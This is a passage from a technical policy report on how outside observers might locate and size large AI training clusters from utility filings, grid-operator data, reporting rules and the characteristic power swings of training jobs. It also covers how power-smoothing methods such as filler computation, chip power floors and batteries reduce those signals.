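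The filings for Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana show how much a reader can learn from such documents. In October 2024 Entergy Louisiana, the local utility, asked the state's Public Service Commission to approve three gas-fired power stations with a combined capacity of about 2.3 GW. The title of the application, in docket U-37425, referred only to a significant customer project in the north of the state. A reader that month could already have inferred that the project was probably a data centre, since hardly any single customer needs new generation on that scale and in 2024 a data centre was by far the likeliest. The application also gave a rough timetable. It did not identify the customer, and the capacity of the power stations was only a loose guide to the site's demand, because a utility also has to keep reserves.

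In December 2024 Meta announced that it would build a data centre in Richland Parish, and documents in the case connect the project with Laidley LLC, a Meta subsidiary. Mark Zuckerberg said the following month that Meta was building a site of more than 2 GW, roughly the scale indicated by the power-station application. An observer who worked only from that application would have found the project and its approximate size about a month before Meta announced it, but could only have guessed that Meta was behind it.

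Analysts often have to combine several partial records. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that Epoch AI used land-use maps, gas turbine permits and aerial images of cooling equipment to study Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio. Statements to investors can also help, because listed companies have legal reasons to make them carefully. Oracle told investors on 10 September 2026 that six of the eight buildings at Abilene had been delivered, which Epoch AI converts to 618 MW (Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*). Epoch AI estimates a start date of around 1 November for the last two buildings, but Oracle had not confirmed this when Kern wrote. A quarter of the 824 MW that Epoch AI lists for Abilene depends on that estimate.

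### How much requested load gets built

Texas officials don't expect all the load in the queue to connect. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the state's Public Utility Commission, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here", and ERCOT's chief executive had already said that the forecast exceeded the growth he expected. In those remarks, neither quantified the difference.

lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, an unsigned compilation of ERCOT's slides, gives a queue of about 439 GW in May 2026. It says that in March ERCOT had approved 9,042 MW to start drawing power and had observed 3,883 MW in operation. The observed load is about 0.9% of the queue, but that is not the chance that a project gets built, because most of the requests had not had time to succeed or fail. Most were less than two years old, and many had start dates in 2028 or later.

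The 2022 queue is a fairer test because its projects have had longer to start operating. According to the compilation, the queue had grown about 11.5 times since 2022, which implies about 38 GW then. At most about 10% of that load was running in March 2026, some four years later, and less if some of the operating load joined the queue after 2022. The share could still rise, since slow projects may yet be finished. As a rule, then, an early-stage request with nothing else to support it should be given a low probability of running within four years, perhaps one in ten or less.

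The odds are much better for projects with approval to start. The 3,883 MW in operation is 43% of the 9,042 MW approved, or 30% if ERCOT counts the two categories separately. Timing probably explains part of the shortfall. Transmission owners in PJM told FERC that many data centres begin with much less load than they eventually reach, so low demand in a site's first year doesn't mean that the developer exaggerated.

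Forecasters try to correct for all this before publishing their load forecasts, and the corrections can change. Until 2026, ERCOT could count projects at an earlier stage. From 2027, its forecast will include only large loads with a signed connection agreement that meets the new state standards, according to Vegas. If the 2027 forecast is much lower than the previous one, the rule change may explain most of the drop.

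PJM forecasts rising summer and winter peaks, using adjustments that utilities submit for large loads they expect. It predicted that peak demand would grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with 30 GW of that from data centres. This figure isn't comparable with ERCOT's 474 GW, which is a total of connection requests rather than a forecast. PJM's numbers are most useful by zone. AES Ohio expected more than 6.3 GW of new load by 2032, which would nearly triple its peak. In northern Illinois, the utility ComEd's latest adjustment showed 11 GW of extra demand by 2040, up 6 GW in a single year. An observer can use a jump like that to decide which utility's applications to read next, but not to determine whether the cause is one enormous campus or many ordinary ones.

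### Sales statistics and compulsory reporting

After a site starts up, the utility's sales figures combine its consumption with that of other customers. The companies' own reports are often no more specific. *Information Is Power* (Maksimov, 2026) cites a review of 13 major operators of AI data centres, which found that only Meta and Apple regularly reported their data centres' electricity use separately from that of the rest of the company. Amazon, for instance, could combine its data centres with its warehouses and grocery shops in one total. Only Google had published the electricity use of its AI hardware.

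Maksimov argues that Congress should require each facility to report to EIA the consumption of its IT equipment, cooling and power systems, and how much of its computing was training and how much was inference. Large loads would also be subject to NERC's binding reliability standards, which would require developers to provide technical models and live consumption data. This goes well beyond the survey that EIA proposed in November. Maksimov bases the proposal on grid planning and energy policy, but an authority checking compliance with a rule on large training runs would also want the breakdown between training and inference. In Texas, Abbott had said he would work with legislators on mandatory electricity and water reporting, but after his defeat it will be up to others to pursue that plan.

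Operators object mainly for reasons of security and commercial secrecy. In Texas, KEDT reported, an ERCOT vice-president said that concern about exact locations might partly explain why so few developers had agreed to publish their answers. The location argument is weak for the largest sites, which anyone can find on a satellite image. Secrecy about the tenant, the hardware and the division of computing is easier to defend, since competitors could learn a good deal from those details. Confidential reporting to a regulator would address most of that objection and still give the regulator the information it needs, provided somebody checks the answers.

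The European Union already requires confidential reporting under its Energy Efficiency Directive and Delegated Regulation 2024/1364. Data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power must report every year, except those used for defence or civil protection. The reports cover installed IT power, annual energy use, the energy used by the IT equipment, and the site's location and operator. National authorities and the European Commission can see the individual entries, but the public database gives only totals for countries and the EU. The directive also requires operators to publish much of the same information themselves, but an exception for legally protected business secrets gives them considerable room to withhold it.

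In China, two state-owned companies, State Grid and China Southern Power Grid, supply electricity to almost the whole country. They handle connection applications, metering and billing, so they hold most of the records that in the United States are split among utilities, grid operators and commissions. The Chinese government is therefore in a strong position to find a large cluster on its territory. The public gets consumption totals for regions and industries, which are too broad to identify a single site. A foreign inspector would need the government's agreement to see anything more, even when checking that same government's declarations under a treaty.

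## Looking for the load in grid-operator data

Filings show planned construction. Once a cluster is running, grid operators also count its demand in the figures they collect, some of which they publish within hours. The chance of spotting a cluster in those figures depends mostly on how much other demand is in the same total.

### What a running cluster does to public data

EIA publishes hourly demand for each balancing authority, the organisation that matches generation to demand in a given territory. Two of these, PJM and ERCOT, also publish figures for smaller zones. A few city utilities, including Seattle's, are balancing authorities, but Memphis's utility is not, so any grid power the Colossus sites use is included in the much larger total for the Tennessee Valley Authority.

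A cluster that trains around the clock adds nearly the same number of megawatts to every hour, while most other demand rises and falls with people's routines. Suppose a city uses 800 MW at night and 1,200 MW during the day. A 300 MW cluster would raise those figures to 1,100 MW and 1,500 MW, which keeps the gap at 400 MW but lowers the ratio of day to night from 1.5 to about 1.4. New homes and offices would usually add more demand during the day than at night.

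The best hours to check are at night in spring or autumn, when demand is lowest because people use little heating or air conditioning. The day-night ratio can mislead on its own because rooftop solar panels also flatten the daily profile, reducing daytime demand from the grid without affecting demand at night.

Prices can provide a second clue. US grid operators publish wholesale prices for thousands of points on the network, and each price has three parts:

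local price = energy price + cost of losses + cost of congestion

Congestion costs arise when a transmission line reaches its limit and the operator has to run a more expensive power station on the far side. A new cluster behind a congested line can raise the local price, but may not affect it if there is spare capacity nearby. A line outage can have the same effect as a new load, so a price rise is a clue to a cluster's location but little guide to its size.

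### How visible is a 300 MW step?

The table compares a 300 MW step with average demand in five areas. *From Barrier to Bridge* (Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures for the three regions, and Seattle's comes from the annual total that Epoch AI uses. AES Ohio says 6.3 GW of new load would nearly triple the peak in its PJM zone, which implies an existing peak of about 3.3 GW. The zone's average would then be about 1.9 GW if its demand varies as much as PJM's. The forecast errors are assumptions: 2% for a region, 3% for a zone and 4% for a city, since customers' ups and downs cancel out less in a small area.

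| Area | Average demand (MW) | 300 MW as a share | Assumed day-ahead forecast error (MW) | Step divided by error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PJM | 94,507 | 0.3% | 1,890 | 0.16 |
| ERCOT | 54,381 | 0.6% | 1,090 | 0.28 |
| New England | 13,127 | 2.3% | 263 | 1.1 |
| AES Ohio zone | about 1,900 | 16% | 57 | 5 |
| Seattle | about 1,030 | 29% | 41 | 7 |

In Seattle or the AES Ohio zone, a sudden 300 MW step in load would stand out within a day or two. In New England, it would look like an ordinary forecast error on any one day, but an error of that size in the same direction every day for two weeks would be hard to explain by chance.

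In PJM, the 300 MW step is only a sixth of the usual daily error of 1,890 MW. Averaging over many days helps because random errors partly cancel. If each day's error were independent, the error in an average of *n* days would shrink with the square root of *n*, and reducing it to half the size of the step would take (2 × 1,890 ÷ 300)², or about 159 days. But PJM's forecast growth in peak demand, 32 GW over six years, averages 2.3 GW per 159 days, nearly eight times the step. Even a 1 GW site would be only about half of the usual daily error. Public totals for a region that large are practically useless for finding a single cluster.

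Real clusters are harder to detect than this because few of them start all at once. If a developer adds 30 MW a month, each addition is smaller than Seattle's daily error, although the total after ten months is obvious. Grid operators' own forecasts can also hide the change, because models that are updated with recent demand soon include the cluster in their baseline, and the error disappears while the load remains. An observer can avoid this by fitting a demand model to weather and calendar data from before the suspected start, then comparing its predictions with actual demand afterwards.

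If the cluster has its own substation, the utility can measure the cluster's demand from the grid there, without any of these calculations. The control room gets a new reading every few seconds, so operators could see a 30 MW addition on the day it happened.

### Studies that looked for data centres in grid data

Most research starts with known data centres and works out their effect on the grid. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026), the source of the Harvard-led estimate, assigns each site's estimated consumption to the power stations in its balancing authority, in proportion to their annual output. This method can't detect a load because it starts with an estimate of that load. New Jersey State Policy Lab's *How We Are Mapping the Hidden Cost of AI* (2026) describes researchers who couldn't locate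 the state's data centres directly, so they mapped them from permits for backup diesel generators.

In a Columbia University thesis, *The Hidden Environmental Footprints of Large-Scale AI Training*, Choi (2026) looked for training itself during two periods at Google. Choi believes that Google trained the language models GLaM and PaLM in Mayes County, Oklahoma, from November 2021 to February 2022, and part of Gemini 1.0 at Council Bluffs, Iowa, in mid-2023. Choi did not have Google's power data, so the thesis uses the hourly emissions that large fossil-fuel power stations report to the US government, on the reasoning that nearby stations would have to run harder while Google was training.

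The first step was to work out which stations were electrically close to each data centre, because distance on a map is only a rough guide. Detailed network data would have answered this, but FERC's programme for sensitive grid information refused Choi's request for it. Choi used congestion prices from roughly two years before training instead. Principal component analysis, a statistical method, reduced thousands of price series to at most ten common patterns and gave every location a list of numbers, φ, for how strongly its price followed each one. The closeness of power station *i* to the data centre's pricing point *r* is then the cosine of the angle between their lists:

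closeness = (φᵢ · φᵣ) ÷ (‖φᵢ‖ ‖φᵣ‖)

A value of 1 means the two prices respond to congestion in the same way, and 0 means their responses are unrelated. Choi counted stations at 0.67 or above as close and those between −0.1 and 0.1 as distant. Choi then estimated what the close stations would have emitted without the training, using a weighted mix of distant stations chosen to track the close ones before training began.

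In Oklahoma, the two nearby coal-fired power stations each emitted 114,000 to 151,000 tonnes more carbon dioxide a month than this estimate in three of the four training months. In Iowa, three coal-fired stations each emitted about 105,000 tonnes more in June 2023 and 160,000 more in July, though the statistical support was weaker. Gas-fired power stations showed no comparable overall rise, but those near Council Bluffs ran more evenly between day and night, as a constant new load might cause.

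The effect in Oklahoma is far too large to come from the training runs. In November 2021 the two coal stations together emitted 302,000 tonnes more than expected. By Choi's averages, they emitted about one tonne per megawatt-hour, so the extra generation was about 302,000 MWh, or 420 MW throughout the month. PaLM used 6,144 of Google's TPU v4 chips, and the whole cluster that Google announced in Oklahoma the following May had about 9,000. Even if each chip needed as much server power as an H100, a newer chip that draws far more, a site with all 9,000 would need only about 16 MW, less than 4% of the estimated effect.

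Something else must explain nearly all of the rise. The Oklahoma group has only two coal stations, so the end of a long repair or a new fuel contract at one of them might be enough to explain it. The results also depend on how Choi measures emissions. December 2021 has the strongest result when the model uses logarithms of emissions, but isn't significant when it uses tonnes. And Choi had to infer the training dates from public announcements.

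The thesis gives no chip count for Gemini 1.0, so the same check isn't possible for Iowa. But the July excess there implies roughly 700 MW of extra coal generation, more than the IT power of all but three of the AI sites that Epoch AI listed in late 2026. A single training run in 2023 is unlikely to have caused it. To check a study's claim that it found AI training in grid data, readers can convert the effect into megawatts and compare it with the number of chips.

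### The Northern Virginia disturbance of July 2024

Data centres are easier to see in grid data when many of them disconnect at once. NERC's *Incident Review* gives the best public account of such an event, which began just after 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024 when a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt transmission line.

Protection equipment switched off the line within 42 milliseconds, as it should. Many faults are brief, so the line's controls were set to reconnect it automatically, with up to three attempts at each end. This fault was permanent, so every attempt caused another fault. The area had six faults in 82 seconds. Each lasted less than a tenth of a second and lowered the voltage on the affected phase to between 25% and 40% of normal.

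Data centres switch to backup power during such dips, and how they return to the grid depends on the backup system. A battery-based UPS usually carries the load during the dip and returns it to the grid when the voltage recovers. Some sites use a heavy flywheel to carry the load until a diesel engine starts, and staff normally have to switch these sites back by hand. Many of the data centres in this event also had controls that counted dips. After a set number, typically three within a minute, the controls moved the site to backup power and kept it there until somebody reconnected it.

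The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 MW of load dropped off the grid at that moment and stayed off for hours. In total, the grid lost about 1,500 MW of load, all from data centres. Utilities had not disconnected any of it.

Power stations were now producing more than customers were using, so the grid's frequency rose from its normal 60 hertz to 60.047 and took about four minutes to settle. Local voltage climbed to 7% above normal, and operators brought it down by switching off capacitor banks, which support voltage when demand is high. NERC concluded that neither rise had threatened the grid, but warned that larger losses of load could.

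The sudden loss of 1,500 MW of load in Virginia caused a frequency change that was measurable across the whole eastern grid. At the same ratio, losing a single 300 MW cluster would raise the frequency by less than 0.01 hertz, which would be hard to distinguish from normal variation.

The event also doesn't show whether the data centres were running AI workloads. According to Maksimov, 60 data centres disconnected, averaging 25 MW each. Many small sites with similar protection settings can produce the same drop in load as one very large cluster.

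### The larger event of July 2026

The loss of load in Northern Virginia on 22 July 2026 was more than twice as large. A mechanical failure disabled a 230-kilovolt line at 7:56 a.m., and 2,970 MW of data-centre load disconnected from the grid, according to PJM. The loss raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. The two losses add up to more than the final total of about 3,800 MW, perhaps because some sites from the first wave had already reconnected. Demand across PJM fell from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW.

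Even a drop of 3,779 MW is easy to miss in hourly data. Only four minutes of the hour remained when the line failed, so the event lowered that hour's average by about 250 MW, or 0.25%. The drop would be much larger in the next hour's average if the sites stayed on backup power, but an observer couldn't tell the cause from the total.

These events set a minimum for data-centre load in an area, because sites can't disconnect load they weren't drawing. Guidi and colleagues estimate that 142 large data centres in Virginia used 21 TWh in the year to April 2025, an average of 2.4 GW. The 3.8 GW drop in July 2026 shows that demand was well above this by then. Growth and sites missing from the sample may explain much of the gap.

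Measurements of the losses vary too. PJM says a similar event in February 2025 involved about 1.5 GW, while Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says* quotes NERC's chief engineer as saying 1.8 GW. A single published figure for a sudden loss could easily be wrong by a fifth.

### Fast ramps, and what NERC wants to know

A data centre can also change its demand quickly when the grid is working normally. Bashir and colleagues say that AI sites can ramp by tens to hundreds of megawatts per second when a training job starts, saves its progress or recovers from a failure. In POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*, NERC describes large drops and oscillations within seconds, too fast for operators to respond.

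Hourly data average out nearly all of these changes in load. If a 300 MW site stops completely for one minute, its average for the hour falls by 5 MW. A crash that lasts half an hour lowers the average by 150 MW, which might be visible in a city's figures but not in those of a large region.

Grid companies also have limited knowledge of these sites. When NERC surveyed them after an earlier alert in September 2025, their models couldn't predict how 77% of operating data-centre load (25,504 of 33,282 MW) would behave in a disturbance, according to SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand*.

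NERC responded with its Level 3 alert of 4 May 2026, its highest level. Besides the recorders and the question about a site's purpose, NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026) asks planners to collect the following from each site:

- The lowest and highest demand expected in each season, with a construction schedule if the site will grow.
- The share of power that goes to IT equipment at different levels of demand.
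- The fastest expected rise and fall in demand, in megawatts per minute.
- The settings of the UPS and protection equipment, including when the site would return to the grid after a disturbance.
- Details of on-site generation and when the site expects to use it.

These answers would be useful for sizing a cluster. If a site's declared peak is 300 MW, with 80% going to IT equipment, its IT power is 240 MW, and there is no need to assume a PUE. The alert also calls for transmission owners to test new sites at full load where possible, with the computers installed and running. Those tests would provide a measured figure to check against the declared one. The ramp rates are less helpful for identifying training, because a rate in megawatts per minute can miss a swing that rises and falls within a second.

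The alert doesn't give NERC a central list of clusters. Grid companies had to reply by 3 August, but the questions were mostly about how much work the changes would take and when the companies would make them. Information about individual sites stays with the planners and transmission owners.

Binding rules may produce a better list of large computing sites. On 16 July FERC ordered NERC to submit mandatory standards for computing loads by the end of 2026, along with criteria for registering their owners. NERC's working definition covers sites of 20 MW or more that connect at 60 kilovolts and have more than 1 MW of IT load. The proposed standards reportedly passed their last industry vote in October (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*), and NERC reportedly submitted them to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational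 Load Reliability Requirements*). NERC already publishes the names of the power companies it regulates. If it does the same for computing sites, the register could become the most complete public list of large sites in the United States, though it would also include cryptocurrency mines and ordinary data centres.

### Other loads that look similar

A large, flat load in grid data could belong to several other kinds of customer:

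| Load | Hour by hour | Second by second | What helps to distinguish it from a training cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency mine | Flat for long periods | Can drop suddenly after a voltage dip | Often shuts down when power prices are high |
| Aluminium smelter | Flat | Changes slowly | Can't stay off for many hours without damage |
| Semiconductor factory | Flat | Changes slowly | Separate permits and a large workforce |
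| Steel mill with electric furnaces | Rises and falls with each batch | Very large, fast ramps | Regular pauses to empty and refill the furnaces |
| Inference or ordinary data centre | Daily cycle | Fairly smooth | Demand follows users' waking hours |

Cryptocurrency mines are the hardest to rule out, because they also consist of thousands of computers running around the clock. They react to faults in much the same way as data centres. In January, NERC (2026) announced a review of mines that had cut their demand after voltage dips, and its report on the Virginia event mentions similar incidents with oil and gas loads. A sudden drop in demand after a fault therefore can't distinguish a mine from a cluster.

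A load's response to power prices is a better test of whether it is a cryptocurrency mine or an AI cluster. A mine earns little per megawatt-hour, so its owner often turns it off during the few hours a year when power is very expensive. An AI company has far more money tied up in its chips and loses more by leaving them idle. If a 300 MW load disappears on a hot afternoon just as prices spike, and again at the next spike, it is probably a mine. The test is weaker if the AI company has agreed to cut its demand in emergencies, as some do in return for an earlier grid connection.

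Smelters and semiconductor factories can use several hundred megawatts, and in rare cases about 2.4 GW, according to Bashir and colleagues. Both can look much like a training cluster in hourly data. Steel mills are more similar at short timescales. Bashir and colleagues quote an official at Texas RE, which oversees grid reliability in the state, comparing AI data centres with steel mills because of their "very fast, very large ramps". But an electric furnace melts a batch of scrap, often in about an hour, then draws much less power while workers empty and refill it. A training job can run for weeks without such regular breaks.

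## Recognising the power swings of a training job

All the chips in a training job pause at the same time, usually for between a fraction of a second and a few seconds. The resulting rise and fall in power is the most distinctive electrical sign of training.

### Why the chips pause together

In a large job, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and work on their own share of the data. They repeat the same cycle, called an iteration, many thousands of times:

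1. In the forward pass, each group runs its data through the model and measures the error in the output. The chips draw close to full power.
2. In the backward pass, each group works back through the model to calculate gradients, which indicate how to change the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. Power stays high.
3. The groups combine their gradients over the network, an operation called all-reduce. Most of the arithmetic circuits have nothing to do while they wait, and power falls towards idle.
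4. Every group applies the same combined change to its copy, and the next iteration begins.

No group of chips can continue until the slowest group has finished, so the power draw of tens of thousands of chips rises and falls in step. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025) reports that the drops can come more than once a second or once every tens of seconds, depending on the scale of the job. Engineers can overlap some of the communication with computing, but most jobs still have a substantial wait at the end of each iteration. Asynchronous training, in which the groups don't wait for one another, avoids this wait but can make the model less accurate.

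A job can also have faster rhythms. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) describes ripples of 5 to 30 hertz (Hz, cycles per second) within the high-power part of a slower cycle. Mughees and colleagues give communication periods of 25 to 50 milliseconds, which correspond to 20 to 40 Hz.

Other interruptions are less regular. The job periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of its current state, so that a crash doesn't destroy weeks of work. *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey, 2025) reports that power can fall almost to zero during a save, though typically for only a few milliseconds. Network problems during an exchange can leave the chips idle for up to a few seconds. A hardware failure can stop the whole job until engineers or software restart it from the last checkpoint. When a run ends,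 the load stays low until the owner has more work for the chips.

### What the recordings show

Choukse and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA published the best public recording of these swings. They measured the power of H100 racks during a large production training job and split the waveform into its component frequencies. Most of the energy in the swings lay between 0.2 and 3 Hz, or cycles of a third of a second to five seconds.

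In *EasyRider*, Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026) reused the recording to test a battery system and found that the largest dips came about every 22 seconds (0.045 Hz). An observer looking only for a pulse of about once a second would miss them.

The recording shows the shape of the swings better than their size at a whole site. Choukse and colleagues say that a data centre's power can swing by tens of megawatts in extreme cases, citing a Supermicro case study of xAI's Colossus rather than their own measurements. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues quote a similar statement from Meta's paper on Llama 3, about a cluster of 24,000 H100s with roughly 30 MW of IT power. A swing of tens of megawatts would be most of that cluster's load. Meta's statement also covers the start and end of a job, so swings within ordinary iterations were probably smaller. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing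 AI Power Spikes* puts the swings across its cloud business at tens or even hundreds of megawatts, again without a recording from a utility meter.

### The size of a swing

The swing at the grid connection depends on how far the chips' power falls and on the chips' share of the site's load. Jensen and colleagues say that an H100's power drops by about 80% during communication, so a job on 50,000 chips might go from 35 MW to 7 MW. The 35 MW figure works out to 700 watts per chip, which covers only the chips. If chips use about 40% of an AI data centre's power, as Epoch AI estimates, the site's total power would fall from about 88 MW to 60 MW, a drop of 32%.

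Mughees and colleagues describe much deeper falls, in which the whole facility's power drops towards an idle level of 20% to 25%. This seems too low for a routine pause, because fans, pumps and network equipment keep running. It may be closer to the level reached when a job stops for longer.

Take a cluster that draws 130 MW while computing, about the average draw of a site with 100,000 H100s, and suppose its power falls by 30% in each cycle:

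swing = 130 MW × 0.30 = 39 MW

The site's power falls from 130 MW to 91 MW and then recovers. If the cycle lasts one second and the pause takes a fifth of it, the average is 0.8 × 130 + 0.2 × 91, or about 122 MW, and hourly data would show only that average. If the fall takes a tenth of a second, power drops at 390 MW per second. Jensen and colleagues say that a fast gas turbine can change its output by 10 to 20 MW per minute, so it would need two to four minutes to follow a single 39 MW swing.

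The swing also shows up at more than one frequency. A pulse with sharp edges is mathematically the same as a sum of smooth waves, at the basic cadence and at multiples of it. For a swing *A* with a pause that takes up a fraction *d* of each cycle, the wave at *n* times the cadence has this amplitude:

amplitude = (2*A* ÷ *n*π) × |sin(*n*π*d*)|

For the example cluster, that gives 14.6 MW at 1 Hz, 11.8 MW at 2 Hz and 7.9 MW at 3 Hz. Real iterations vary in length, so a recording is more likely to show energy spread across a band than distinct peaks at these evenly spaced frequencies.

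### How inference differs

Inference is not synchronised across a site. Each request to a language model begins with prefill, when the chips process the whole prompt at close to full power. They then produce the answer a piece at a time during decode, often at less than half of full power. Requests arrive at irregular intervals, and nobody knows how much work an answer will take until the model finishes it.

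Mughees and colleagues compare power measurements from chips running training and inference. The training traces have repeated drops, while the inference traces have irregular bursts that vary with the workload.

The difference grows when many servers run at once. Suppose the power draw of each of 10,000 servers fluctuates by about 3 kW. If they all fluctuate together, the site's power swings by about 30 MW. If they fluctuate independently, most of the changes cancel out, and the typical swing grows only with the square root of the number of servers, reaching about 100 × 3 kW, or 0.3 MW.

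Real sites fall between these extremes. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues reproduce a Google chart with fluctuations of about 1.5 MW at a conventional cloud data centre and 15 MW at an AI data centre. They call this a difference of about 15 times, but the second figure is ten times the first. The chart compares AI with ordinary cloud computing, so it doesn't measure the difference between training and inference.

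That gap may be narrowing. A large model can need many servers to answer requests, and a communication delay can leave them all waiting at once. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect inference to cause more grid problems as it moves to larger groups of servers, though still fewer than training. A regular swing of tens of megawatts is strong evidence of synchronised computing on a very large scale, which for now usually means training, but a swing of 1 or 2 megawatts is harder to interpret.

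### The limits utilities set

Utilities worry about these swings because power equipment has natural frequencies, and a load that pulses at one of them can make the equipment oscillate more and more strongly. Choukse and colleagues put these frequencies below 1 Hz for long transmission lines between regions, at 1 to 2.5 Hz for generators close to one another, and at about 7 Hz to more than 100 Hz for turbine shafts. In simulations, the effects can spread well beyond the site.

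A utility can limit how fast a site's demand rises or falls, in megawatts per second, and how far it may vary over short periods. It can also limit oscillation within a range of frequencies. Choukse and colleagues give the example of a limit that allows the range from 0.1 to 20 Hz to contain at most 20% of the total harmonic energy, a measure of all the oscillation in the load. That range includes the 0.2 to 3 Hz band, where they measured most of the energy. The dips every 22 seconds repeat too slowly to fall within the range, but the limit could still apply to them because dips with sharp edges also produce oscillations at multiples of their frequency, which enter the range from the third multiple, at about 0.14 Hz.

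These numbers are examples, not a national standard. In a Microsoft blog post, BrijeshW (2025), in *Power stabilization for AI training datacenters*, says that the limits on oscillation vary with the utility and its generating equipment. Some grid operators have begun to write rules specifically for computing sites:

- Ontario's grid operator has separate sections on periodic oscillation, load fluctuation and load ramping in IESO's *Technical Requirements for Large Computational Loads Connecting to the Ontario Power System* (2026). The first version is dated 1 May and the third 3 September.
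- Alberta's grid operator cites steep ramps and intermittent demand as reasons for new rules in AESO's *Connection Requirements for Transmission-Connected Data Centres*, and it issued a guide to the requirements in June 2026.
- In Europe, the grid operators of Denmark and Finland appear in a list of final and draft rules for large loads, ESIG's *Large Load Performance Requirements*.

Strict limits can be expensive. In *Considerations for Load Power Variability Requirements*, a presentation on how to write such rules, Isaacs warns that strict limits could make otherwise good projects unfeasible, and that badly chosen ones could still miss real problems.

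An oscillation limit that engineers wrote for one site suggests that they expected its load to pulse. A general limit is weaker evidence of a pulsing load at any one site, because it also applies to computing sites that never train a model. Either kind of limit is a reason to expect some form of power smoothing.

### Filler computation

The quickest way to smooth the swings is to run extra work on idle chips. When software detects a pause in the training job, it runs matrix multiplications, usually ones whose results aren't needed, until the job resumes. Firefly, a system of this kind built by Choukse and colleagues, could hold a chip's power as high as its full rated level. It slowed training by less than 5% but used a considerable share of the servers' CPU capacity.

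Oracle uses its own version, which sends each chip a stream of tiny tasks and times them. A busy chip takes longer to respond, so the software can react to a pause in about 5 milliseconds. Oracle says the loss of training speed is minimal, but its published test used an artificial workload. Even a small slowdown matters to the owner, because a 5% slowdown adds five days to a 100-day job.

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that the wasted electricity can also cost a gigawatt-scale site tens of millions of dollars a year.

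Filler work slightly raises the average load. If it filled every pause at the example cluster, the site would draw a constant 130 MW instead of an average of 122 MW. An observer couldn't recognise the extra 8 MW without knowing what the site would have drawn otherwise.

### Controls in the chips

NVIDIA's GB200 has built-in power-smoothing controls, which BrijeshW says Microsoft helped develop. The operator can set how quickly a chip's power may rise and fall, the minimum power it holds during pauses, and how long it holds that minimum after work stops. The chip burns extra power to stay above the minimum.

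Choukse and colleagues tested a floor of 65% of the chip's rated power on real GB200s, using an artificial load that switched on and off. They then simulated a 90% floor on the H100 recording, which increased energy use by 10.5%. The GB200 doesn't allow a floor above 90%, and brief peaks can still reach at least 110%, so power can still vary by at least 20% of the chip's rating. That is too much for some utilities. For example, a 100 MW job couldn't meet a 10 MW limit on short-term variation.

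The controls may also wear out. GB200s have a counter that tracks how much of the feature's limited life the operator has used. Choukse and colleagues consider its expected life reasonable compared with the usual five years for a chip. Oracle, which was promoting its own software, estimates that built-in smoothing on newer NVIDIA racks lasts only one to two years, depending on use. If Oracle is right, operators have a good reason to turn the feature off whenever the utility doesn't require it.

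### Capacitors and batteries

Energy storage can smooth power without burning the difference. It charges while the chips wait and discharges when they start computing again.

The power supplies in NVIDIA's GB300 racks contain capacitors that store 65 joules per chip. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* compares the new power supplies with the old ones in a GB200 rack training a language model. The new ones cut the peak power drawn from the grid by 30% and removed most of the rapid variation. A meter that averages over 15 minutes wouldn't have recorded those peaks, so the change shouldn't affect size estimates based on billing data.

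If a chip's power drops by 1 kW, 65 joules of capacitor storage can offset the drop for only 65 milliseconds, close to the 60-millisecond limit that Jensen and colleagues give. A pause of 200 milliseconds would need about three times as much storage. The GB300 therefore also limits power when a job starts and burns extra power when one stops, so that the load changes gradually.

Batteries can cover longer pauses. Jensen and colleagues built a 10 kW prototype, about a tenth of the size needed for an AI rack, and tested it with the recording from Choukse and colleagues. The prototype kept changes in grid power to no more than 10% of the rated load per second and almost eliminated oscillation above 2 Hz. In a separate comparison on an old server with two chips, the prototype used 19% less energy than filler computation. The parts cost about $0.35 per watt, so equipping the example cluster, with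 about 108 MW of IT power at a PUE of 1.2, would cost roughly $38 million. Jensen and colleagues estimate that the batteries would last about 10 to 60 years, depending on the workload.

A site can also install one large battery system near its grid connection. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say xAI chose Tesla's Megapacks for Colossus in Memphis. *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (September 2026) describes controlling such systems as an open problem when the goal is very smooth power.

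### What an observer can still see

Operators install smoothing to protect equipment and meet the utility's limits, but it also weakens the signal outside the site. The table applies the published figures to the 130 MW cluster, with a 0.2-second pause in each one-second cycle and assuming the chips draw 52 MW (40% of the total).

| Smoothing | Approximate swing at the grid connection |
|---|---|
| None | 39 MW |
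| Chip power floor of 65% | 18–23 MW |
| Chip power floor of 90% | 5–10 MW |
| Rack batteries that limit ramps to 10% per second | 0.6 MW |

The higher figures for the power floors allow for brief peaks at 110% of the chips' rated power. The battery figure comes from the control equation that Jensen and colleagues used, and no one has demonstrated it at a 130 MW site. If it held there, the swing would be less than half a percent of the load and hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in demand.

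Slower dips are harder to smooth. With the same batteries, a two-second, 39 MW dip every 22 seconds would still leave a swing of about 7 MW. Stops and restarts are even harder to smooth. If a failure halts the job for ten minutes, covering a 39 MW drop would mean storing 6.5 MWh or wasting that much electricity. Most of the systems here would only make the change more gradual.

The location of the smoothing equipment also matters to an inspector. With one large battery near the grid connection, the utility's meter may show a steady load while the cables inside the site still carry the full swing. Batteries in the racks remove the swing from those cables too, and filler computation removes it at the chips.

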